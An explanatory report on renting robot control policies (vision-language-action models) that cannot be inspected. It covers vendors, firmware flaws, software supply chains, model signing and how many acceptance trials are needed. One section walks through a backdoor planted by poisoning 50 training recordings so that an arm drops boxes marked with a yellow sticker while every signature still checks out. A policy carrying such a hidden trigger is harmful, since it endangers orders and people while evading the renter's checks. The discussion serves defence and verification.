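# Trusting a rented robot control policy that cannot be inspected

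## What it means to rent a robot control policy

A control policy is the function that turns a robot's observations, and often an instruction, into its next movements. Engineers used to build a separate one for each machine and each job. Many newer robots instead run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network policy that takes camera images, joint readings and a written instruction and returns actions. One VLA can control several kinds of robot and perform many tasks, so a company can offer it to outside customers.

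The vendor owns the policy and either runs it on its own servers or supplies it in a form that the renter cannot open. The renter may be a robot maker, a warehouse operator, one person with a robot arm, or a software agent that calls the policy as a tool. The renter is responsible for what the robot does, but usually cannot read the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set by training), the training data or the code that serves the model's outputs.

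Vendors often compare renting a robot control policy to using a language model. An app developer who needs software that understands text can call an existing model over the internet, and Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that builds models for other firms' robots, argued in February that robotics lacked such a ready-made layer. The technical setup is similar, but a person can read a chatbot's reply before using it, whereas a robot starts to carry out the model's reply within a fraction of a second, without anyone checking it first.

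### One control cycle

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a Physical Intelligence model of about five billion parameters in enough detail to follow one turn of the loop. The robot first assembles an observation: images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist, sometimes one at the rear) and the current position of every joint. The request also carries a prompt. It names the task and the current step, such as picking up a peeler, and may add the speed and quality wanted. The model returns an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 of them. With oₜ for the observation at time t, C for the prompt and π for the policy:

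π(oₜ, C) → aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊₄₉

Each action is a set of target positions. Two arms with six joints and a gripper each need 14 numbers per action, or 700 for a reply of 50 actions. A simple controller on the robot drives the motors towards each target in turn. Most of the robots in the paper take 50 actions a second, so a full chunk holds one second of movement. However, they execute only 15 or 25 actions before the model starts on a new chunk from new pictures.

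Computing a chunk takes time, and sending pictures to a distant server adds to the delay, so the robot keeps following the old chunk while the model prepares the next. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to handle a lag of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds. If the robot sends an observation every 25 steps and each reply takes the full 240 milliseconds, the last action before the robot switches to a new chunk is based on pictures almost three quarters of a second old. The newsletter Understanding Robots warns that even a half-second delay could lead to a serious safety incident.

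Policy and robot can come from different makers if they use the same format for this exchange. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared interface that connects 42 policies to simulators and real robots, divides the loop between a server that holds the policy and a client that runs beside the robot. The client sets how many actions of a chunk to execute, so a renter can make the robot look more often without the vendor's help. The server may keep a memory of the task so far. XPolicyLab abandons a trial if the server restarts partway through, because the new process lacks that memory. Because of this memory, an unchanged policy can give two different replies to the same picture, which makes a changed policy harder to detect.

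LiveKit's *Remote inference*, a guide to running robots from the cloud, lists as an advantage that operators can update a policy without reinstalling software on the robot. But this means the robot's behaviour can change while every file on it stays the same, so the renter can't tell from those files whether the policy has changed.

### The packing example

The running example is an invented firm with 20 packing stations, each with two robot arms. Each station packs 600 orders a day, so the firm ships 12,000. The firm rents the policy that controls the arms. Each request to the policy returns a chunk of 50 actions, and the arms execute 50 actions a second. A station that completes every chunk before requesting another therefore observes its table once a second. If every station instead requests a new chunk after 25 actions, each observes its table twice a second, and together they send 40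 requests a second.

A planner, which is a language model, reads the order, splits it into steps and calls the policy with an instruction such as "put the mug in the small box". Existing products fill this role. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) gave developers access to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that calls digital tools and writes multi-step plans. Google Cloud's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a later version that orchestrates robots and tools.

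The planner in the packing hall is also a renter of the policy, and it gets little information back. A policy may return only movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, for example, lists images, text and actions as the model's inputs and actions as its only output. With such a policy, the planner has to check the cameras to find out whether the mug is in the box.

At this scale, small failure rates add up. *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* (Li, 2026), a survey of the new services in the Chinese outlet GeekPark, reports a claim by the vendor Dexmal that robots using its service to feed parcels onto a conveyor succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. If one order in a hundred failed, the packing hall would have 120 spoiled orders a day.

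### What was on offer in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and a rival start-up, Generalist, each opened a waitlist for its best models. Both offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the process. The customer uploads recordings of its own robot at work. Physical Intelligence then fine-tunes a model on its own computers, training it further on those recordings. The customer's robot sends camera images and other sensor data to the finished model through a gateway and receives a list of actions.

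The company's showcase includes Almond, a robot maker. After four days of work with the API, Almond's two-armed robot removes burrs from spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Physical Intelligence also worked directly with Actor, whose wheel loader fills a dump truck in Utah with no operator inside the loader. The vendor chose these examples, and a filmed run doesn't show how often the machine fails. Most of the applications shown ran on cloud servers, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some had network connection problems.

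Generalist introduced its general-purpose model, GEN-1, in April, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The newsletter Understanding Robots compared the application forms from Physical Intelligence and Generalist. Physical Intelligence asks how many hours of teleoperation data the applicant has, meaning recordings of a person controlling the robot remotely. Generalist's questions about the robot's shape extend to underwater machines. Its form does not mention fine-tuning, though according to the newsletter, customers will probably need it to get the most from the model.

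Google started earlier, in June 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) gave a small group of testers a VLA that runs on the robot itself. Google has since made a planner available to developers generally, but it still limits access to the policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the page for its current VLA, has a waitlist for interested developers.

Other vendors ask for less preparation. Dream Labs, which launched in the same month, offers a model that fixed two-armed robots can use without fine-tuning. Dexmal's service returns predicted actions to the customer's program, which executes them and retries failed requests.

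Some of these arrangements are only loosely rentals. Dream Labs charges by the robot's operating time, according to Li. Physical Intelligence had published no price by 24 October, when 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* examined the launch, and Understanding Robots cites a report that the company does not yet charge its partners. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, put the valuation under discussion at about 20 billion dollars. A renter in 2026 therefore deals with well-funded companies that have very little history as suppliers, so there are few past outages, forced upgrades or accident claims to judge them by.

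### What the renter can see

With black-box access, a user can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, a user can also read the model's weights and internal activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between picture and action. How much of the model a renter can see depends on how it is supplied, as does the number of people who can alter it after delivery.

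| Form of supply | Where the model runs | What the renter can examine | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | The vendor's servers | Requests and replies | The vendor, at any time |
| Sealed program on the robot | The renter's robot | Requests and replies; sometimes the encrypted file and its network traffic | Whoever controls updates |
| Downloadable weights | Wherever the renter likes | Weights, activations and the published code | The renter |
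| Robot with its policy built in | The robot, the maker's servers or both | Often only how the robot moves | The robot's maker |

A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model still cannot inspect it. The packing firm would know every recording it had uploaded, but the vendor keeps the model trained on them, and that model is built from a base model the firm has never seen.

Sealed programs suit robots that cannot wait for a network. Understanding Robots recounts that Sunday Robotics moved its software from cloud servers onto its humanoid because unsteady home Wi-Fi was hurting the robot's performance. If the vendor gives the renter access to the sealed file, the renter can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. Matching hashes show that the file is the same as last week's, but the renter still can't tell from them how the program will respond to a picture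 of a mug.

Some policies have downloadable weights, but not always the one a renter wants. Physical Intelligence released the weights and code of π0, its first general-purpose policy, in February 2025, and now offers its latest models through the API. With white-box access, a researcher can probe five billion weights in ways that no API permits, but cannot simply read off what the robot will do next. Downloading the weights also does not by itself provide the recordings used to train the policy.

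A robot sold with its policy built in may reveal the least to its buyer about how it works. Understanding Robots notes that Figure, which makes humanoids, has so far talked only about selling hardware and software together. One buyer of the cheap version of a Unitree robot dog could only steer it with the supplied controller; versions that accept the owner's programs can cost three to four times as much. Genesis AI's *Introducing Eno* (2026) promises an optional screen showing what the robot is "thinking and doing". The screen may help a bystander, but it doesn't let the buyer inspect the policy, because the maker's own software determines what appears there.

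### Why vendors withhold the weights

The most obvious reason for a vendor to host a policy rather than hand over its weights is the risk of theft. Understanding Robots argues that companies already find it hard to protect weights stored inside robots they build themselves, and that weights on another firm's hardware are easier to steal. Hosting keeps the weights under the vendor's control, but competitors who can query the model freely through an API can still learn a good deal about it and may manage to reproduce it. According to the newsletter, the leading companies will probably never open their APIs to everyone.

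Hosting also lets the vendor replace the model quickly and learn from customers' use of it, which Physical Intelligence says helps it improve its models. But many customers want to run the policy on their own premises. Industrial and government buyers in China want this because their data may not leave the site, 钛媒体 reports, and both October waitlists ask whether applicants need to run the model locally. Vendors seem more likely to compromise by supplying sealed programs than by publishing weights.

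These are ordinary commercial motives, so a vendor's refusal to hand over weights is not a sign of bad faith. But without the weights, the renter has to find other evidence about whether to trust the policy.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether a rented policy can be trusted means asking four questions: who made it, whether it is the version that was tested, whether it behaves acceptably, and what happens if it does not. Evidence that settles one of these questions often has no bearing on the others.

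The packing firm wants to know that its policy comes from the company on the contract, and what that company built it from. Signatures and build records can establish much of this, but they don't show whether the policy controls the robot well.

If the firm tests the policy for two weeks in March and likes the results, its approval covers only one set of weights and one serving program. By April, the vendor may be running something else under the same name. Physical Intelligence advertises that it can rapidly update the models behind its API. Customers may welcome updates that improve the robot, but an update soon after testing leaves them with a version they haven't tested. Remote attestation, a protocol in which a machine provides signed evidence of the software it is running, can help the firm detect such a change, but it doesn't show how good the software is.

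The renter needs to test the policy's behaviour on its own robots and goods. Dream Labs tested fine-tuning in simulation on a range of robot bodies, and Li reports that most followed instructions better afterwards but some did not. An average across robots is therefore weak evidence about the one in the packing hall. The firm also has to define "acceptably". It might tolerate a dented carton every day but never a blow to a worker's hand.

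The last question is what surrounds the policy: speed limits on the arms, fences, a stop button, someone to clear jams, and a contract that specifies who pays. 钛媒体 lists responsibility for failures as one of the hurdles for robot APIs everywhere. If the vendor supplies only logs and evaluations, and takes no part in acceptance, rollback or compensation, the parties have no firm terms to put in the contract. Good safeguards can make up for poor answers to the other questions. For example, a policy of doubtful origin that stacks foam blocks inside a locked cage can do far less damage than one with flawless documentation that handles knives beside people.

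### Who could cause harm

The evidence a renter needs also depends on whether they suspect accidental faults or deliberate ones. A check that finds accidental faults may miss a fault hidden by someone who knows about the check.

A rented policy can also perform badly because of an honest mistake. A vendor may train a policy on images with the colours stored in one order and then serve it images with the colours in another. The software doesn't crash, but the robot performs worse. *XPolicyLab* fixes how the server handles images to rule out this kind of silent fault, and mentions camera names and gripper scaling as conventions that can go wrong in the same way. The mistake can just as easily be in the renter's own code.

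A cost-cutting vendor acts deliberately but does not intend to injure anyone. It might answer some requests with a smaller model, or use less computation on each. For example, π0.7 refines every chunk in five passes, and a vendor could try three to save electricity. The packing hall would still receive 50 actions in the right format.

A malicious vendor, or one malicious employee of an honest vendor, could plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. The attacker would also be well placed to learn which tests the customer runs.

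Suppliers further up the chain are harder to see. Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on Gemma 3, a published vision-language model, and trained it partly on open robot datasets and material from the web. A companion model that generates images of the next goal is built on BAGEL, an image generator developed elsewhere. The packing firm has a contract only with the vendor. If someone tampered with a dataset or a base model, the vendor could unknowingly pass on the damage under a valid signature.

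An outsider on the network can attack the connection between a packing station and a cloud server without touching the model. The attacker might read the camera images, or alter or delay the actions. Encryption and authentication protect against reading and altering, but they don't prevent delay. A station that requests a new chunk after 25 of its 50 actions has half a second of movement left, and it must have a safe way to stop if the next chunk doesn't arrive in that time. A bad connection can cause the same delay without an attacker.

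## Checking where the software and the model come from

The packing firm's arms run software from many suppliers. The arm's maker writes the firmware, the permanent software on the robot's own computers. Middleware carries messages between the programs on the robot. The vendor's client library sends camera images to the policy and receives action chunks. The policy runs from a model file, which the vendor tuned from a base model using recordings of people controlling robots.

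Someone who alters any of these can change how the arms move. The firm can examine what runs in its own hall, but it depends on documents for everything on the vendor's side. Some of these documents are cryptographically signed, so the firm needs to know how much a valid signature proves.

### Robot firmware

The maker can alter the robot's firmware through updates, and anyone who gains root access (unrestricted control of the robot's operating system) can alter it too. An intruder with this access can change the robot's behavior without altering the rented policy, because the firmware sits between the policy and the motors. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a warning from Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who broke into a Unitree G1 humanoid, that an attacker could replace the robot's onboard AI models, tamper with its movement logic or disable collision detection.

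Most of the documented cases concern Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. Researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Another maker's robots may have fewer known flaws only because fewer people have looked for them.

Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service that let Unitree, or anyone else with the right key, take full control of a robot over the internet. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-2894 in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. Unitree later said it had closed the service. An owner can't confirm a repair on the maker's servers by looking at the robot, but can block the robot's outgoing connections.

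Andreas Makris, who discovered the Go1 flaw, and Kevin Finisterre published another, called UniPwn, in September 2025. It was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a robot on Wi-Fi. It gave anyone within range root access to the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The flaw affected all these models because all Unitree firmware derives from the same codebase, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

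The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped responding in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Unitree named no firmware version in the statement quoted by IEEE Spectrum, so an owner could not use it to check a particular robot. A buyer usually can't tell whether such flaws are introduced on purpose or through sloppy development. Makris raised this question about Unitree and called both answers equally bad.

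In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more flaws he had found in the G1 EDU. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes how an attacker on the robot's local network can gain root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes how an attacker within Bluetooth range can do the same. Both flaws affect firmware up to version 1.5.2. Unitree's cloud service had made the Bluetooth attack easier, because it would give any logged-in account a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot.

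Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him a bounty. Unitree had not confirmed a repaired firmware version when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared on 28 August. Four days later it released version 1.5.5.0, which blocks the Bluetooth attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. The local-network flaw can be exploited without Bluetooth, so a G1 owner should ask Unitree about each CVE number separately.

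Industrial arms like those in the packing hall have security flaws too. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in PolyScope 5, the operating system of Universal Robots' arms. Anyone who could reach a particular network service on the arm could run commands on its controller. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, and an owner can check the version number on each arm.

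An ordinary owner can often check only a version number, but a specialist with physical access to the robot can do more. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined a G1 by analysing its software, watching it run and testing its cryptography. He told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

Buying rules based on country of origin don't replace these checks. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission put new robotic quadrupeds and humanoids on an import blacklist, according to ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*. A Unitree salesperson said the company had licences for all its current models. The rule therefore restricts future robots but doesn't change the firmware on existing ones.

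### What a signed release proves

A maker signs a release in two steps. It computes the file's hash, then uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to turn that hash into a signature s. The robot carries the matching public key. Before installing a file F, the robot computes the file's hash H(F) and checks it against the signature:

Verify(public key, H(F), s) → valid or invalid

The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed since the maker signed it. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so extracting it from a robot doesn't let someone forge a signature.

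Unitree encrypted its firmware updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material that protected the encryption. According to NIST's (2026) entry for CVE-2026-1442, an outsider could alter an update and a Unitree robot would accept it. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree offered on 26 February 2026. No one had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so the more likely danger is an update from an unofficial source, or a second-hand robot whose previous owner changed the firmware. As of June, the security firm Positive Technologies listed no repaired version in its entry for the flaw, *PT-2026-22294*.

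A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed these exact bytes, but that person may have stolen the key. The code may also contain a bug that a later release fixes, and an attacker could offer the old release with its genuine signature. Robots should therefore refuse to return to earlier versions. Even a valid signature on the newest file doesn't show that the robot is running that file. Showing that requires measured boot, which records each piece of software the machine loads as it starts.

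### Middleware and SROS 2

Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. It is a set of libraries and tools that run on an ordinary operating system. Programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. One program might publish camera images while another publishes joint targets. The programs find each other on the network and send their messages using DDS (Data Distribution Service), a messaging standard.

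The maintainers of ROS 2, the maintainers of the chosen DDS software and the robot's maker can all alter this layer. Much of the code is open, so the packing firm can read it and compare its installed packages with the published ones. But an attacker may not need to change any code, because in ROS 2's default setup DDS neither checks who sent a message nor encrypts it. A program on another computer on the same network can publish its own joint targets.

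CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, a notice from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes firmware on Unitree's Go2 robot that accepted certain DDS messages without authentication. An attacker on the local network could plant a program that would run with root access when someone pressed a button on the controller. Restarting the robot did not remove the program.

SROS 2 is a set of tools for switching on DDS's security features. The operator first creates a certificate authority, a master key for signing certificates. Each program then gets its own private key, a certificate signed with the master key, and a signed list of the topics it may read or publish. When two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate and permissions, and they can then encrypt what they exchange. The operator also has to make these rules compulsory, because SROS 2 has a permissive setting in which a program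 without keys starts up unsecured.

The packing firm could let only the vendor's client publish joint targets and give each of its 20 stations separate keys. It could then test the setup by connecting a laptop with no certificate. If the laptop can read the camera images or move an arm, the security is off.

A flaw in Shark's robot vacuums showed why separate keys matter. Each vacuum had a digital certificate for Shark's cloud service, but the certificate's permissions were too broad. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher used the certificate from one vacuum to control another he had bought. The certificate was genuine, so checking it could not have stopped him. Shark had repaired the permissions by 20 July 2026, and owners did not need to do anything.

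SROS 2 can verify that a joint target came from a program with permission to send it, but an intruder who has taken over that program can use its keys, and a badly trained policy can send dangerous targets through a secure channel. The DDS software can also contain flaws. An older database of robot flaws kept by the security company Alias Robotics includes February 2023 entries on failures in how two DDS products, OpenDDS and Cyclone DDS, handled the chain of certificates. The firm therefore needs to track its DDS version as well as its SROS 2 settings.

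### The client library

The vendor's client library runs inside the packing hall and handles every image and every action. The vendor can change its behavior with each release. So can anyone who steals the vendor's password for the package index where customers download the library, or who maintains another library it depends on.

Downloading from the official source offers limited protection. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework for Python contained a credential stealer. A planner like the packing firm's might use this kind of package. In the same week, Optimizely, which runs experiments on its customers' websites, confirmed that an attacker had exploited its platform to plant malicious code on those sites. The attack hit 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN.

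A thief with a stolen API key could use the rented policy at the packing firm's expense. A tampered client library would be worse, because it could change the 700 numbers in a reply before they reached the arms, and the vendor's logs would still contain the correct ones.

A simple precaution, which developers call pinning, is to record the hash of a tested version and refuse to install anything else. This prevents unexpected updates, but it also delays fixes and doesn't protect against tampering already in the tested version.

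A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to draw one up. When researchers announce a flaw in a component, the firm can search its lists and know within minutes which stations use that component. But a vendor's list may be incomplete. For example, a tool that reads the declared dependencies can miss code that a programmer copied in by hand. Even a correctly listed component can contain a flaw that nobody has found.

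Build provenance covers how the vendor turned its source code into the file that customers download. The best-known framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). A build service fetches a particular version of the source code, compiles it, and signs a statement containing the file's hash, the source version and the build instructions. The customer checks the signature, confirms that its own copy's hash matches the one in the statement, and confirms that the source and the build service are the ones it expected.

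SLSA level 1 only requires such a statement to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts, so a malicious script cannot forge the statement.

This check catches a thief who has the vendor's upload password and publishes a file built on a laptop, because the thief has no valid statement for that file. If the thief instead slips a change into the vendor's source code, the build service will compile it and sign an accurate statement about the resulting file. The packing firm would see the identifier of the source version, but could not read that code unless the vendor gave it access.

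### Unsafe loading in LeRobot

LeRobot is an open-source library for training and running robot policies. Like XPolicyLab, it can run the policy on a server and a client beside the robot. In versions up to 0.5.1, the connection between the two has a flaw that NIST lists as CVE-2026-25874.

LeRobot's server and client both loaded data from network connections using pickle, Python's built-in method for turning data into bytes and back. Pickled data can contain instructions, which Python carries out while loading it. The connections had no authentication or encryption, so anyone who could reach the server or client could run a program of their choice on it.

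NIST published the entry in April 2026. It doesn't list a fixed version, so anyone using a later release should check the release notes for the fix rather than assume that a higher version number includes it.

The flaw also matters to renters who have never used LeRobot. A client that unpickles replies lets whoever controls the server run programs on the renter's computers, even if the contract covers only movements. The packing firm can avoid this by asking which format the replies use and having the client accept only a fixed layout of 50 rows of 14 numbers. A reply in that layout can't install software, though it can still make an arm move dangerously.

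### Which flaws have repairs

These were the repairs that owners could point to in early December 2026.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 remote access (CVE-2025-2894) | Unitree, or anyone with the service's key | Unitree says it closed the service |
| UniPwn, several Unitree models | Anyone within Bluetooth range | Unitree announced most fixes in September 2025 without naming versions |
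| Unitree update key (CVE-2026-1442) | Anyone who could get an altered update installed | No repaired version listed as of June 2026 |
| Unitree G1 EDU, local network (CVE-2026-76639) | Anyone on the robot's network | No separate confirmation of a repair |
| Unitree G1 EDU, Bluetooth (CVE-2026-76640) | Anyone within Bluetooth range | Cloud check added; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
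| LeRobot (CVE-2026-25874) | Anyone able to reach the server or client | Affects versions up to 0.5.1; NIST names no repaired version |
| Universal Robots PolyScope 5 (CVE-2026-8153) | Anyone able to reach the exposed service | Repaired in 5.25.1 |

On 2 December, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, with help from the security firm VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1 per cent) describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

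The database has 255 records specific to robots. In 167 of them (65.5 per cent), an attacker on the network needs no login and no action by the user. The analysts judged that 81 (31.8 per cent) could seriously affect physical safety, though this is not a count of proven attacks. They found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for AI software.

Where no fix is confirmed, the maker may have repaired the flaw quietly, or announced a repair without a version number, as Unitree did with UniPwn. Other flaws remain open. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* reports three flaws and no solution for the Vision 60, a quadruped that armed forces use. One of them lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in.

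The records also don't match attacks one to one, since VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* gives four CVE numbers for UniPwn alone. VicOne has a commercial interest in the subject, and its researchers also organise the Robotic Hacking Village, so its safety ratings deserve more caution than its counts. Still, the individual cases support the same conclusion as the totals, because none of the flaws in the table needed a poisoned model. Attackers could use ordinary weaknesses in wireless setup, network services and updates, and the packing firm can check for many of those before it spends money on rarer threats.

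### The model file

The vendor's staff and anyone who breaks into the vendor's storage can alter the model file of a hosted policy. If the model is downloadable, anyone who takes over the account that publishes it can also alter the file.

Some older model files use Python's pickle format, so loading one can run hidden instructions on the computer. Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids this by storing the weights as plain numbers, which the loader reads into memory without running any instructions from the file. The file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each block of weights by name with its number format, shape and position, and then the weights.

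The safetensors format protects the computer while it loads the file. Converting a harmful policy to safetensors doesn't change its weights, so it produces the same movements and remains harmful. A downloaded model may also come with separate Python files that describe its structure, and anyone who runs those files is trusting their author.

A renter who uses a hosted API never loads the model, so safetensors protects the vendor's server, not the computers in the packing hall. The renter still has a reason to ask whether the vendor uses it, because an intruder on that server could alter the replies to every customer.

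Model signing applies the method for signed releases to models, which may consist of dozens of large files. The vendor hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. A customer who has the files recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The check fails if a file is missing, if there is an extra one, or if even one of π0.7's five billion weights has changed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a specification for this in 2025.

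A customer of a hosted API has no files to hash, so the vendor can show a valid signature for one model and answer requests with another. For a hosted policy, the signature is useful only with remote attestation, which ties it to what the server is running.

### The base model and the demonstration data

The developer of a base model such as Gemma 3 can alter it before release, and someone else can alter the copy that a vendor downloads. The vendor can rule out an altered copy by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. The packing firm can ask for the base model's name, version and hash, and for evidence that the vendor compared the hashes.

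Comparing hashes can't link the finished policy to its base model, because fine-tuning changes the weights and gives the new file an unrelated hash. The vendor could issue a signed record of the training run that lists the hashes of the base model, the training code, the data and the result. This record resembles build provenance for software but is harder to check. A second engineer can often rebuild a program from its source and get an identical file, but repeating a large training run is expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations usually produce slightly different weights. In practice, the renter relies on whoever signed the record.

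More people handle the demonstration data than any other part of the policy. According to ChinaTalk, Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, has collected more than a million hours of real-world data. It pays people about 12 dollars per usable hour to do housework with its grippers and submit the recordings through an app. One person would need 114 years to watch a million hours of recordings without a break, so nobody at a vendor can have seen all of its training data. Much of what contractors collect gets rejected, but while screening can remove blurred or clumsy recordings, a deliberately misleading one may look competent.

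Thousands of volunteers also record data from their own robots and publish it. In 2026 robotics became the second most common type of dataset on Hugging Face, after text generation, according to UA.News' *Dane z robotyki stały się drugim najpopularniejszym typem danych na Hugging Face* (2026). A vendor that trains on these datasets depends on people who have no contract with it.

The packing firm can fully check only the recordings it made itself. It can keep their hashes and ask the vendor to confirm that the fine-tuning used the same files and no altered versions. For other recordings, it can request a list of datasets with their sources and hashes. The list would show which recordings the vendor used, but not whether the people in them were acting honestly.

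### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the packing firm's vendor follows all these practices and supplies the policy as a signed file that runs at the packing stations. The vendor buys 10,000 training recordings from a contractor. An employee of the contractor has tampered with 50 of them so that the arm lets go too early whenever a box carries a certain yellow sticker. Training on these recordings can give the policy a backdoor.

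1. The vendor downloads the base model and confirms that its hash matches the developer's.
2. It computes hashes for all 10,000 recordings, including the 50 bad ones.
3. It trains the policy on an isolated system, which signs an accurate record of the code, the data and the result.
4. It saves the policy in safetensors, lists the hashes of the files and signs the list.
5. The packing firm downloads the policy, recomputes the hashes and checks both signatures. Everything matches.

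The employee changed the recordings before the vendor computed their hashes, so the vendor's records are genuine and accurately describe a poisoned model. If the employee had instead altered the policy after the vendor signed it, the fifth step would have failed, because a signature can reveal only changes made after signing.

The paperwork becomes useful if someone discovers the fraud. If the contractor reports its employee in June, the vendor can search its training records for the 50 hashes and identify the affected versions, and the firm can compare that list with the version at each of its 20 stations. Without those records, the vendor would have to suspect every policy it had trained since it first bought from the contractor. The firm would then have to either stop all 20 stations or keep shipping 12,000 orders a day with a policy that might drop them.

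## Testing the policy before accepting it

A signed and fully documented policy can still drop mugs. To find out how often, the packing firm has to run an acceptance test, which is a set of trials on its own stations and goods that needs only black-box access to the policy.

The firm defines the task and the conditions of use, writes down what counts as a failure, chooses the trials, runs them on a single version of the policy, and decides whether to accept it by a rule set before the trials began. The order matters because people who have already watched the arms at work can easily persuade themselves to excuse a failure or stop testing while the results look good.

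### What counts as a failure

The task might be to pack any order of up to four catalogue items within 90 seconds. The conditions are the ranges of hall brightness, item weight, camera position, network delay and other factors within which the firm will use the policy. The test result applies only inside those ranges.

A renter who counts only unfinished orders could accept an arm that packs every box but slams into the table on the way. A renter who counts only broken safety limits could accept an arm that never moves. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies that vendors deliver as sealed programs or APIs, count a trial as a failure if either thing goes wrong:

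failure = goal not reached, or total safety cost > d

The safety cost is the total of the unsafe moments in a trial, and d is the maximum the renter allows. The packing firm might tolerate a second of excess speed when nobody is near but set d to zero for contact with a person.

If the firm only counts failures, a dented carton matters as much as a bruised hand, so it also needs a stricter rule for dangerous failures. For example, it could end the test the first time an arm enters the space reserved for workers. The firm should also decide before the test which unclear cases count as failures. If the vendor's server replies late and the arm stops halfway through an order, that counts as a failure, because the firm is renting the whole service and not just the model.

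### From trials to a failure rate

Suppose each trial fails independently with the same probability p, and the firm sees k failures in N trials. When failures are rare, the observed rate k/N is a poor estimate of p. Twenty trials without a failure give a rate of zero and a textbook plus-or-minus margin of zero, which would mean that the policy never fails.

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound avoids this problem. For 95 per cent confidence, it is the failure rate at which the firm would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing k failures or fewer. It is the value of p that solves

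Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i trials out of N. Statistical software finds the answer as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k.

With no failures, only one term of the sum remains, and the firm can work out the number of trials by hand:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5 per cent, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the firm needs 59 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same number.

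The 95 per cent describes the test rather than the policy. If the firm applied this rule to many policies that each fail at least 5 per cent of the time, it would accept no more than about one in 20 of them.

If a station packs its 600 daily orders in ten hours, each order takes a minute. Each test trial might take two minutes longer, because someone also has to inspect the box, record the result and lay out the next order.

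| Failure rate to rule out | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail | Trials if two may fail | Hours on one station, no failures | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 3 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 15 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 150 | 12 |

An afternoon of clean trials therefore does not rule out 600 spoiled orders a day. To support a rate of at most one spoiled order a day across the hall, the firm would need almost 36,000 clean trials, which would take about 1,800 hours on one station.

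Serious injuries have to be much rarer than that. Ruling out a rate of one serious injury per million orders would take about three million trials without one, or 250 days of the hall's entire output. No acceptance test can include that many trials, so protection against injury has to come mainly from limits on the arms.

### When a trial fails

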